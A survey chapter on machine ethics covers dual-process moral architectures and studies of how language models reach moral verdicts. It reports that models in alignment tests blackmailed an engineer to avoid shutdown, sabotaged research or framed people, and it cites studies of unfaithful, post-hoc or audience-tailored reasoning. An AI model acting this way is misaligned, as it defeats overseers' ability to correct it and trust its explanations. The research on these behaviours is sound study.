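Dargasz's bridge agent could reason about its duties, but it relied on the simulation to identify who was in the water. Delphi could respond to almost any situation a user described, but it rated genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". These failures are roughly opposite, so some designers have tried to join a quick part that recognises situations to a slow part that reasons about them. Their designs resemble combined models of human judgement, such as Greene's and Cushman's. Such a machine also needs a way to settle disagreements between its parts, for example when the quick part of a care robot favours hiding the pills in the jam and the slow part finds a reason not to.

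### LIDA

LIDA is a computer model of human thinking from Stan Franklin's research group at the University of Memphis. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) explained how it could make moral decisions. They argued that the mechanisms LIDA uses to choose any other action can also handle many moral choices, with feelings, rules and virtues all influencing the result, so they did not add a special moral faculty.

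The model builds on Bernard Baars's 1988 global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. These processes compete for attention, and the winner sends its information to all the others. That information is then conscious, at least in the sense that the whole system can use it.

LIDA senses, attends and acts in a repeating cognitive cycle. Suppose a care robot running LIDA holds out a spoonful of medicine and the resident turns her head away. What the robot sees activates nodes in its perceptual memory that represent, for example, the spoon, the resident, a refusal and various feelings. The active nodes enter a workspace and call up related memories, perhaps of the last time she refused. Small programs called codelets assemble these into a model of the situation. The model may contain too much to process at once, so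 attention codelets each pick out a part of it, and the parts compete. If the part showing the refusal wins, LIDA broadcasts it to the rest of the system. Procedural memory holds templates for actions, each with a context, an action and an expected result. The templates that fit the broadcast then compete, and the robot carries out the winning action, such as lowering the spoon.

Wallach and colleagues estimate that one cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in humans, and that cycles overlap, so people complete five to ten a second. In their view, most moral decisions take only one cycle. A faster alarm mechanism bypasses attention, as when a driver brakes before becoming aware of the car ahead.

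Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation. Each feeling has its own node, which is always positive or always negative and varies in strength. A strong feeling makes LIDA more likely to attend to the information attached to it, and then more likely to choose some actions over others. If the robot links a distressed face to a negative feeling, the resident's distress will draw its attention and make it more likely to lower the spoon. But feelings can attach to the wrong things. Wallach and colleagues mention that negative feelings towards outsiders can turn into prejudice, which is one reason they wanted rules and deliberation to correct quick responses. They also left open whether a number representing a feeling could do everything that a bodily feeling does.

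Deliberation takes many cycles and usually begins because a situation seems new. LIDA's version comes from William James, who in 1890 described a decision as a contest between ideas. In LIDA, some attention codelets propose an action, others object to it and others support it. Wallach and colleagues work through the case of an employee who uses Photoshop at work and is tempted to copy it onto a home computer.

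The idea of copying the program wins attention, so LIDA writes the proposal into the workspace and starts a timer. Copying is associated with stealing, which brings up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector uses the rule to form the thought that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When that thought wins attention, it stops and resets the timer. A supporter then brings up the work the employee would do at home for the company, and the timer starts again. An objector replies that the employee would also do personal projects. If the timer runs out with no further objection, LIDA strongly activates the action, and only an emergency is likely to prevent it.

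This doesn't go on forever, because a codelet loses strength each time it wins attention and each new run of the timer is shorter than the last. Suppose the timer first runs for 2 seconds and loses a quarter of its length at each restart, so that the runs last 2, 1.5, 1.13 and 0.84 seconds. If the objection takes one second to come back to mind, it will block the proposal three times but arrive too late the fourth time, and the employee will copy the program without having answered the objection.

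The decision therefore depends on how strongly and quickly each consideration returns, as well as on whether it is a good reason. Wallach and colleagues accept this because people also decide under time pressure, with objections unresolved. They expected a strong rule to outlast a weak proposal. The agent would then have to think of a better proposal, which here might be asking the company for a second licence.

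Deliberation can also change LIDA's quick responses. If the rule against stealing comes up repeatedly in similar cases, LIDA may form a new node for "don't copy software without a licence", with links to negative feelings. The node then becomes active as soon as the temptation arises and keeps the proposal to copy from coming up. This gives LIDA a mechanism for the effect Pizarro and Bloom described in people, in which earlier reasoning shapes later intuitions. Copying can also become automatic in cases where licences often permit a second copy, provided deliberation has allowed it at least once.

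Much of this existed only as a design. LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for sailors in the US Navy. Parts of LIDA were running in 2010, while others had yet to be programmed. Nobody had yet designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to, or the codelets that would detect morally relevant facts such as a pained expression. LIDA also had no process for monitoring a deliberation and cutting it short, and no way to represent what other people believe or want. The employee's dilemma describes what LIDA should do rather than what a program did. Wallach and colleagues wrote that only building and testing a complete LIDA could show whether it had enough moral skill, and they called the model morally neutral.

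### Kuipers's robot and the purpose of morality

Whereas LIDA's designers began with human thinking, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers began with trust. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) argues that a society prospers when its members cooperate, and that cooperation requires trust, which makes people vulnerable to one another. In his account, morality and other social norms exist to discourage people from exploiting that vulnerability. This reverses the usual view that morality is basic and trust results from it because people can rely on those who behave well.

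Kuipers uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what happens without such norms. Two prisoners must each decide whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each spends a year in jail. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets four years. If both testify, each gets three years. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does: zero years instead of one, or three instead of four. But if both reason this way and testify, they serve six years in total, compared with two if both had stayed silent.

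A robot that maximises its own reward could fall into the same trap. Its designers could in principle include other people's welfare in the reward, but Kuipers thinks this is hard in practice, because the known methods assume very simple interactions and require a great deal of knowledge and computation. Norms need less of both. When everyone drives on the right, for example, drivers don't have to negotiate with each oncoming car and can all go faster.

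A robot that follows norms must sometimes act without time to deliberate, and it must learn because the situations it faces are too varied for a short list of rules. Kuipers argued that no single ethical theory can meet these demands and gave each theory a different role. The robot stores cases, an approach drawn from virtue ethics, in which people learn from examples of good conduct. Deontology supplies rules. Utilitarian calculation is usually too slow for an urgent choice, so the robot uses it afterwards to review what it did.

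The robot stores all its moral knowledge in one format:

⟨S, A, S′, v⟩

S is a situation, A is the action someone took, S′ is the resulting situation and v is a moral evaluation, such as good or bad. A case can be a detailed record of something the robot has just experienced, or a much less detailed story that someone told it. A case with only a few features amounts to a rule. The story of Cain and Abel is one case of a killing, and "thou shalt not kill" is the same case with nearly all the detail removed. A less detailed case matches more situations but distinguishes less well between them.

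Kuipers gives an example with two cases about people called P and Q:

- ⟨S1, A2, S2, bad⟩: P and Q are fighting, P kills Q, and Q is dead.
- ⟨S3, A4, S4, good⟩: P and Q are arguing, they reach an agreement, and both are alive.

The robot now meets a conflict, S, that resembles both S1 and S3. S1 counts against killing (A2), and S3 counts in favour of reaching an agreement (A4). The robot can also act to make the situation more like S3 and less like S1. Suppose the robot is P, and Q is a resident who is pulling at its medicine trolley. The robot could let go, which would turn the struggle into an argument that the two could settle by talking.

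The robot retrieves cases and adapts their actions quickly, then evaluates the result later, when there is time. It stores the episode as good if the resident calms down, and as bad if she walks off with the trolley and swallows someone else's pills. After a bad episode, it will look for a better action than simply letting go next time. Over a longer period, the robot compares many similar cases to find which features predict a good result. It may find that the resident's name makes no difference but that the lock on the trolley does, and form a rule to lock the trolley before letting go.

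Explaining decisions is another slow way to learn. A robot that has to justify a decision may discover its own mistake, and the listener may correct it. If the decision was good, the listener can learn from the robot.

Most of the difficulty lies in steps that the notation leaves out. The robot needs a measure of similarity, because its judgement depends on whether a tug on the trolley is more like a fight or an argument. It also needs a source for v. Kuipers listed both as open problems, along with how a robot could learn a concept such as self-defence. In the article, Kuipers sketched an architecture but did not report building it.

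Kuipers expected robots to earn trust through ordinary conduct. Self-driving cars very rarely have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and harming their passengers in a crash, although people often ask about this choice. Near misses are much more common, and a car can learn from them to slow down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may be running after it. It can also signal its intentions and take turns. One car's behaviour would be evidence about others with the same knowledge, so people could quickly learn how far to trust them all, but one shocking mistake could also make people lose trust in all of them.

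Kuipers also cites a finding by Robinette and colleagues that people in an emergency followed a robot's bad advice even when they had evidence that it was malfunctioning. This suggests that good conduct cannot be the only thing that determines trust.

### Learning when to follow rules

*A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a 2023 workshop paper that draws on dual-process theory, proposes a controller that learns from experience how much weight to give to moral rules and how much to cost-benefit reasoning. In the earlier footbridge calculation, the designer had to choose that weight. Neither LIDA nor Kuipers's robot learns how much to rely on reasoning as such.

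Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, set out the theory more fully. Like Cushman, they connect rule-following with stored values and cost-benefit reasoning with a model of the world. They mean a fairly naive kind of cost-benefit reasoning, based on how many people the obvious outcomes affect and how likely those outcomes are. Their main addition is that people also learn about the two strategies themselves. Someone who breaks a promise for a good cause and sees it end badly may become less willing to break rules of any kind.

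One version of their controller stores a value, Q, for each strategy. After a decision, it updates the value of the strategy that produced it:

new Q = Q + α × (m − Q)

Here m is the person's moral evaluation of what happened, α is again the learning rate and m − Q is the prediction error. If things turned out better than the strategy's past record suggested, its value rises, and if they turned out worse, it falls. The controller relies more often on the strategy with the higher value. A common formula for this in reinforcement learning is:

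probability of using cost-benefit reasoning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Qc − Qr)))

Qc and Qr are the values of cost-benefit reasoning and rule-following, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the choice. If both values start at 0, each strategy has a probability of 50%. With α = 0.2, two cost-benefit decisions that each receive an evaluation of +50 raise Qc to 10 and then to 18. One rule-based decision that receives −80 lowers Qr to −16. If β is 0.05, the probability of using cost-benefit reasoning is now about 85%.

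Another version of the controller estimates how often each strategy leads to a good outcome, which it can do by counting successes and failures. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each strategy, three real successes in a row with one strategy raise the estimate for that strategy from 1/2 to 4/5.

To find out whether people learn in this way, Maier and colleagues gave participants thirteen realistic dilemmas and showed them the result of each decision before the next one. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man has frozen on the ladder to the deck, blocking everyone below. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the others escape. For half the participants, cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well, so the others survived if the man was pushed and everyone drowned if he was not. For the other half, following the rule always turned out well. If they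 left the man alone, he soon fell by himself and the others climbed to safety, but if they pushed him, he pulled the ladder down with him.

In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when that option brought good results. When following rules brought good results, the share choosing the cost-benefit option fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. In some dilemmas, following the rule meant acting, such as quitting a job that involved experiments on animals, so participants were not simply learning to act or to hold back. The results of earlier choices affected what participants chose more consistently than what they judged to be right.

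In the second experiment, Maier and colleagues compared models of what each of 380 participants had learned. When cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, models in which people learned about strategies best explained 89% of participants. When following rules succeeded, those models best explained 28%, and most participants fitted models in which people learned whether to act or do nothing. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules, so someone who sees that telling the truth turns out well has not necessarily learned anything about killing.

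Learning about strategies carried over to other decisions. In the same experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, against £86.73 from the others. In a larger experiment with 834 participants, donations did not differ reliably overall, but they did among people who had apparently learned about strategies. The effect appeared again among such learners in a final experiment with 727 people, about two hours later and in what looked like an unrelated study.

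In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues tested whether people take the cause of an outcome into account. In 125 rounds, 130 participants sent a runaway wagon towards either a reservoir, where it might cause disease, or a colleague on a closed track. A faulty computer sent it the other way 30% of the time. When the computer worked, participants repeated their choice after 90.2% of good outcomes and 87.0% of bad ones. When it failed, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. These differences are small, but the full analysis indicated that people both became more likely to repeat choices that had preceded a good result and reasoned about what had caused it.

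The workshop paper suggests that a controller like this could make the decisions of AI systems safer, but the experiments tested how well it describes people, not how a machine would behave with it. The participants supplied their own evaluations of each outcome, whereas a machine's designers would have to provide them. A machine could also easily learn the wrong lesson from good luck. Suppose a care robot hides pills in jam three times and nobody notices. If it learns only about that action, it may go on hiding pills. If it learns about strategies, the same ability to generalise that makes the controller flexible may also make the robot readier to lie to the resident's daughter or lock a door without permission.

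Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the recent use of reinforcement learning in machine ethics has sidelined the philosophical literature. They draw on philosophy for clearer criteria of when a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour counts as moral. A robot that follows rules only while doing so benefits it might not meet such criteria.

SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), an architecture that Francesco Fabiano and colleagues described in 2025, divides the work in a similar way. Its fast solvers propose an answer from past experience, and a separate module decides whether to accept it or use a slow solver that reasons through the problem. That decision depends on factors such as the fast solver's confidence and the time left. The group tested SOFAI on finding routes across a grid and on planning problems, but not on moral decisions. The tests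 are therefore evidence that this division of labour can work in a running program, but not that it produces good moral choices.

### Reasonable Machines

In the designs described so far, reasoning helps to produce decisions. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) start from a machine that already makes decisions by an opaque process, typically a neural network. They compare this process to human intuition and would surround it with a slower layer that looks for moral and legal reasons for the machine's proposed actions.

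Benzmüller and Lomfeld draw on research such as Haidt's on post hoc reasoning, which they think serves an essential social function. In a legal system, for instance, what first moved someone to act may not matter as long as the act and the reasons given for it meet the accepted standards. They conclude that a machine need not reveal how its network works if it can give acceptable reasons for what it does.

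Benzmüller and Lomfeld describe two ways to build the slow layer. One uses symbolic logic. Experts would write moral and legal standards in a formal language, and a program would try to derive a justification for the proposed action from them. The other trains a second neural network to produce reasons. That network would be opaque too, but they consider this less of a problem if its reasons consistently meet the standards. They would also like to combine the two methods. With either one, the machine could use the reasons as feedback to train the first network, so that its quick decisions gradually become easier to justify.

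Whether the slow layer can stop a bad decision depends on how designers use it. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want it to "justify and control" the network, and their plan includes checks that an action complies with the standards before the machine carries it out. Justifying an action and checking it are different tasks. Suppose the network proposes hiding the pills in the jam. A module that looks for a justification may find one in the resident's health, but one that checks compliance would also have to consider her refusal and might block the plan.

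The difference matters particularly because Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to admit reasons from deontological, consequentialist and virtue ethics. This wider range makes it easier to find a reason for almost any action. A layer that only had to find one would make the machine better at justifying its actions without improving its behaviour. To control the network, the layer would also have to look for reasons against an action and be able to reject it. GRACE, the later architecture by Jahn and colleagues, determines which actions are permissible before the AI agent acts and blocks the rest.

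*Reasonable Machines* is a research plan with seven areas of work, from formal descriptions of moral and legal values to studies with users. It suggests testing the descriptions on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

### When the two parts disagree

| Design | Fast part | Slow part | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA | Chooses an action in one cycle | Weighs proposals, objections and support over many cycles | Competition for attention, and a timer |
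| Kuipers's robot | Retrieves and adapts similar cases | Evaluates results and forms rules | The time available |
| Meta-controller | Follows moral rules | Compares costs and benefits | Each strategy's past results |
| SOFAI | Proposes an answer from experience | Works the problem out | A separate module that considers confidence and resources |
| Reasonable Machines | Proposes an action by an opaque process | Looks for moral and legal reasons | The slow layer, if it has a veto |

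Suppose a doctor orders the robot to hide the pills, and the robot has obeyed hundreds of ordinary orders from doctors. In LIDA, an objection can stop the plan only if the order seems unusual enough to start a deliberation. Otherwise, the robot may obey within a single cycle. SOFAI has a similar weakness, because a fast solver that is confident and wrong may never trigger the slow one.

In Kuipers's robot, a rule against deceiving patients could count against the plan immediately, since the robot stores rules along with its other cases. If the choice was urgent, fresh reasoning about this resident would usually come too late to help her, though it could protect the next resident. Slow reasoning would have the most power in a Reasonable Machine whose slow layer had a veto, because that layer would have to approve every action.

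A robot with a meta-controller shows that slow reasoning is not always more scrupulous than intuition. Its intuitive rules would forbid deceiving the resident, but its cost-benefit reasoning might well recommend hiding the pills in her jam for the sake of her heart. If reasoning overruled intuition, the robot would hide them.

None of these projects measured whether people trust the resulting machine. Wallach and colleagues mainly asked whether such a machine could make moral decisions at all. Maier and colleagues studied how people learn, and mention trust only as one possible benefit of following rules. Kuipers argues that his design would earn trust, as do Benzmüller and Lomfeld of theirs, but neither argument depends on combining intuition with reasoning. Kuipers says trust comes from seeing a robot follow social norms, so a machine that worked differently but behaved equally well should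 earn as much trust. Benzmüller and Lomfeld say it comes from exchanging reasons, which a purely rule-based machine could also do.

A meta-controller may even reduce trust, since Myers and Everett's participants most trusted the advisor that always refused to sacrifice anyone. A robot with a meta-controller might refuse to deceive a resident in March but agree to do it in June because breaking other rules had worked out well in between, and the resident's family would see only that its behaviour had changed.

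## Do language models judge by intuition or by reasoning, and do people trust them for it?

SOFAI uses separate programs for fast and slow thinking. A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT can also give a moral verdict immediately or write out reasons first, but it uses the same neural network for both. People already ask these models for moral advice, so researchers can study both how a working machine reaches its verdicts and how people respond to it.

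### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its network uses the text so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. They then train it further, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

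Suppose someone asks a model whether it is acceptable to hide a resident's pills in her jam, yes or no. If the model answers straight away, the verdict comes from a single pass through the network, which might give "no" a probability of 0.8 and "yes" 0.2. If the model then explains its verdict, it writes the explanation with the verdict already in the text it is working from.

A model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each sentence becomes part of the text from which the network calculates the next one. The probability of a verdict v on a question q then depends on all the pieces of reasoning r that the model might write:

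P(v | q) = the sum, over all possible r, of P(r | q) × P(v | q, r)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the model's reasoning is mainly about the resident's consent and a 30% chance that it is mainly about her heart. If the probability of "no" is 0.95 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the overall probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. If the probability were 0.785 in both cases, what the model wrote would make no difference to the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins.

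A language model's quick verdict resembles an intuition in Haidt's sense because it appears without visible steps. But the model produces it the same way it completes a sum or a recipe. The model also learned from court rulings, philosophy and advice columns, so a quick verdict may reproduce the result of someone else's careful reasoning.

A language model's written reasoning resembles the conscious reasoning that Kohlberg studied, because it takes longer than a quick verdict and uses ordinary moral language. However, the model produces each token of it with the same kind of calculation as the quick verdict, not with a second, more controlled system. Haidt's definition of reasoning also requires the reasoner to be aware of some of the steps, and nobody knows whether a language model is aware of anything.

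Researchers who look inside the networks are similarly cautious. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) is an exploratory study of a small model from Meta. It leaves open whether training creates a special pathway for moral questions, affects only the wording of moral text, or spreads moral judgement over parts of the network with no obvious connection to ethics. It does not claim that the model's processing is structurally similar to human moral thinking.

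Models can still behave like people in some respects. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) started from Haidt's model and added emotions to descriptions of everyday moral situations. Seven language models rated the same situation as more acceptable when the added emotion was positive, such as pride, and less acceptable when it was negative, such as fear. The additions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible. The effect resembles that in Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment, except that the disgust in that experiment had nothing to do with the conduct people judged. An emotion in a description can be evidence about what happened, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily making a mistake.

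### The same model with and without reasoning

Many developers let users turn a model's reasoning on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used this setting to compare five models' answers with and without reasoning on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and questions about predictive policing. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode. It first gave a verdict, then chose the ethical theory it had applied from a list that included utilitarianism and deontology, and finally explained its answer in a few sentences. Madur took each model's majority answer in each mode and counted how often the two differed.

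| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed the verdict and more often changed the theory the model used to justify it. This looks like post hoc reasoning and fits Bago and De Neys's finding that people usually reach their utilitarian answers before they deliberate.

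There are other explanations, though. A model that reasons well may confirm a quick answer that was already right. The classic dilemmas and their usual answers were probably also in the models' training data. Some of the changes in the theories the models named may be noise. Even within one mode, the theory differed among a model's three answers in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, while the verdict differed in at most 7.

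The models also wrote very different amounts of reasoning. Claude averaged 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, so its 1% is weak evidence of what long deliberation would do. But length doesn't fully explain the differences, because Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts.

Reasoning had more effect in difficult cases. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios. In the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, and reasoning raised this to 6.7. Madur treats the increase as only suggestive, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Reasoning also created disagreement in four of the 79 scenarios.

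Another ten scenarios each came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, age or criminal record. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict depended on this detail in three of the ten scenarios, and with reasoning in only one. GPT-5.5 and Qwen improved from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. The numbers are tiny, but here reasoning corrected some bias in the quick answers, as people expect slow thinking to do.

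Madur found no consistent shift towards utilitarianism across models when they reasoned, although one might have expected it from Greene's original theory. DeepSeek named utilitarianism 43% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, but no single model's change was statistically reliable.

### Reasons before and after the decision

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. Each group had one to five members, who might be young or old, doctors, criminals or athletes. The researchers told the models either to reason step by step and then decide, or to decide and then give their reasons. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the reasons into sixteen types, half consequentialist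 (such as saving more lives) and half deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

About 62% of the reasons models gave were consequentialist when they explained a decision they had already made, compared with about 53% when they reasoned first. But they saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

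Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training, for example between doctors and value, and then builds a consequentialist case for its choice. This would resemble Haidt's account of post hoc reasoning in people. However, the mismatch is a less serious problem than it seems, because Samway and colleagues counted a person's future contribution to society as a consequentialist reason. If a model saves one doctor instead of five criminals and mentions the doctor's future patients, that may be the actual basis for its choice.

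Comparing the models with one another gives better evidence. The kinds of reasons a model used strongly predicted how often it saved the larger group when the models reasoned first, but the link was much weaker when they decided first. Reasons written before a decision therefore seem to be a better guide to it than reasons written afterwards. But this is a correlation, and something else in the network could produce both the reasons and the decision.

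### Testing whether the reasons matter

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its verdict by changing the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. These experiments did not focus on morality. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task, so a model's reasoning may affect its answers to one kind of problem but not another.

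*MoReBench* (2025) applied the method to moral decisions. Human experts had written arguments for both possible actions in 30 cases. The researchers put these arguments where three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, normally write their own reasoning. Arguments against the action a model would have chosen could make it choose the other one. *MoReBench* concludes that chains of thought in its moral cases are "moderately faithful", meaning that they reflect the real reasons for a decision to some extent.

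This is evidence against the view that a language model's moral reasoning has no effect on its verdicts. It does not show that the model's own reasoning usually determines its verdict, since the experts' arguments may have been better than any the model would have written, or just different. Haidt's theory also holds that other people's arguments can change a person's judgement, though the person's own arguments seldom do.

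The reasons a model gives can also leave out what influenced its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave convincing but misleading reasons for answers that a bias had produced. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined thirteen models and found that some gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices on Kohlberg's scale of moral development. A language model is trained on text that contains many high-stage reasons and can produce them for almost any choice, so Kohlberg's scoring would be a poor guide to how it decides.

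A related weakness appears when a model has to work out for itself what matters in a situation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, showed twelve models short videos filmed from a person's point of view and asked what that person should do next. People had annotated 190 of the clips with visible facts, the reasons those facts gave, and the actions the reasons supported, always in that order so that nobody chose an action first and justified it later. The score for a clip was:

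R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

A measures how well the model's proposed actions match the annotators', F does the same for the facts, and S measures whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to each action. If a model scores 0.8 for both actions and facts but 0.3 for support, R is about 0.58, so poor reasons lower the score even when the model chooses sensible actions.

The models often found plausible actions and relevant facts, but struggled to connect an action to the reasons that supported it. In a care home, such a model might rightly suggest calling a nurse when a resident turns her head away, but give the spilt tea as its reason. *NORA* tests whether reasons fit an action, not whether they caused it, so a model could pass by giving good reasons that it made up afterwards.

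### Training models on principles and reasons

Developers also use written reasons during training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own draft answers using written principles, then trained it on the revised answers. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. Both methods resemble the rationalist model because they start from stated principles, but the network still has to learn from examples how to apply them. The objection by Jahn and colleagues therefore still applies, since a principle that the model cites may not be what determined its answer.

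Anthropic has since moved towards relying on Claude's judgement. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judging each situation. In January 2026 the company replaced it with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have, and it uses this document in training.

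Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether training a model on reasons as well as good behaviour helps. Their work followed fictional tests in which Claude models from the previous year sometimes did serious wrong to reach a goal. In one test, a model reading a company's email found that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

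| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| The AI resists them and reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces a moral dilemma | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always behaved well. The researchers got the more thoughtful answers by telling the model that wrote them to consider things like honesty and its own uncertainty. They then removed this instruction before training. Examples that showed reasons for behaving well worked much better than examples that mostly showed the good behaviour.

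The advice examples in the last row gave a more surprising result. In these, a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asked Claude what to do. Claude itself faced no temptation and took no action, yet these examples worked as well as the larger set of temptations with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misaligned behaviour rose to 19%.

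They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that Claude gives the user, because they had turned off its private chain of thought in these examples. Their results therefore show that reading and writing good reasons in training can change what a model does later, but not that the reasons a model gives for a particular decision caused that decision. This resembles Pizarro and Bloom's idea that people's earlier reasoning shapes their later intuitions, though Kutasov and colleagues do not base their method on it. They do mention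 human psychology when they explain their stories, many of which show an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. But that psychology concerns mental health, not how people make moral judgements.

The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the instruction that produced the more thoughtful examples also called for openness and deference to human decisions, and the rewriting step could have improved the advice in many ways at once. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why some of their methods work. They tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and they warn that a score of zero on these tests would not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. One trained model also described "Claude's" beliefs differently from its own, which suggests that it had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

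### Judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company explained that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops most of the detailed guidance on style.

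A model can be faithful to a user without taking every request literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Spec in which a person asks for help comparing job offers, having said earlier that she wants predictable hours. The model can take this preference into account, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it.

In the revision, OpenAI still limits the model's judgement with firm boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which one prevails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version's philosophy much like the old one's. In his view, the five values are still rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character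 and virtue.

A care robot running on such a model would have to interpret the doctor's order about the jam. The doctor wants the resident to take her heart drug, and the robot could help by offering to explain the risk to her again. Honesty and respect for her agency count against hiding the pills, though concern about harm may favour it. The five values identify what is at stake, but the model still has to decide how much each one matters here, a judgement Ross thought people make by intuition. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes, and is exploring new ways to train them in these values.

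### What people think of the advice when they don't know its source

Some researchers have avoided people's general distrust of machines by hiding where the advice came from. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short texts about whether an act was wrong and why. University students had written one text in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. Before they learned that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's texts higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

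Students are not experts in moral advice, so comparing the model with them may have made it look better than it is. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

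Both results concern how good the advice seems to readers, who may be responding to its style. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model that gives religious and secular readers the justifications each group finds persuasive might earn high ratings from both without deserving their trust.

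The blind ratings show that a machine's wording doesn't necessarily make people distrust it. If readers rate a machine's text as more trustworthy than a human's before they know who wrote it, any distrust that appears when they find out must come from their beliefs about machines.

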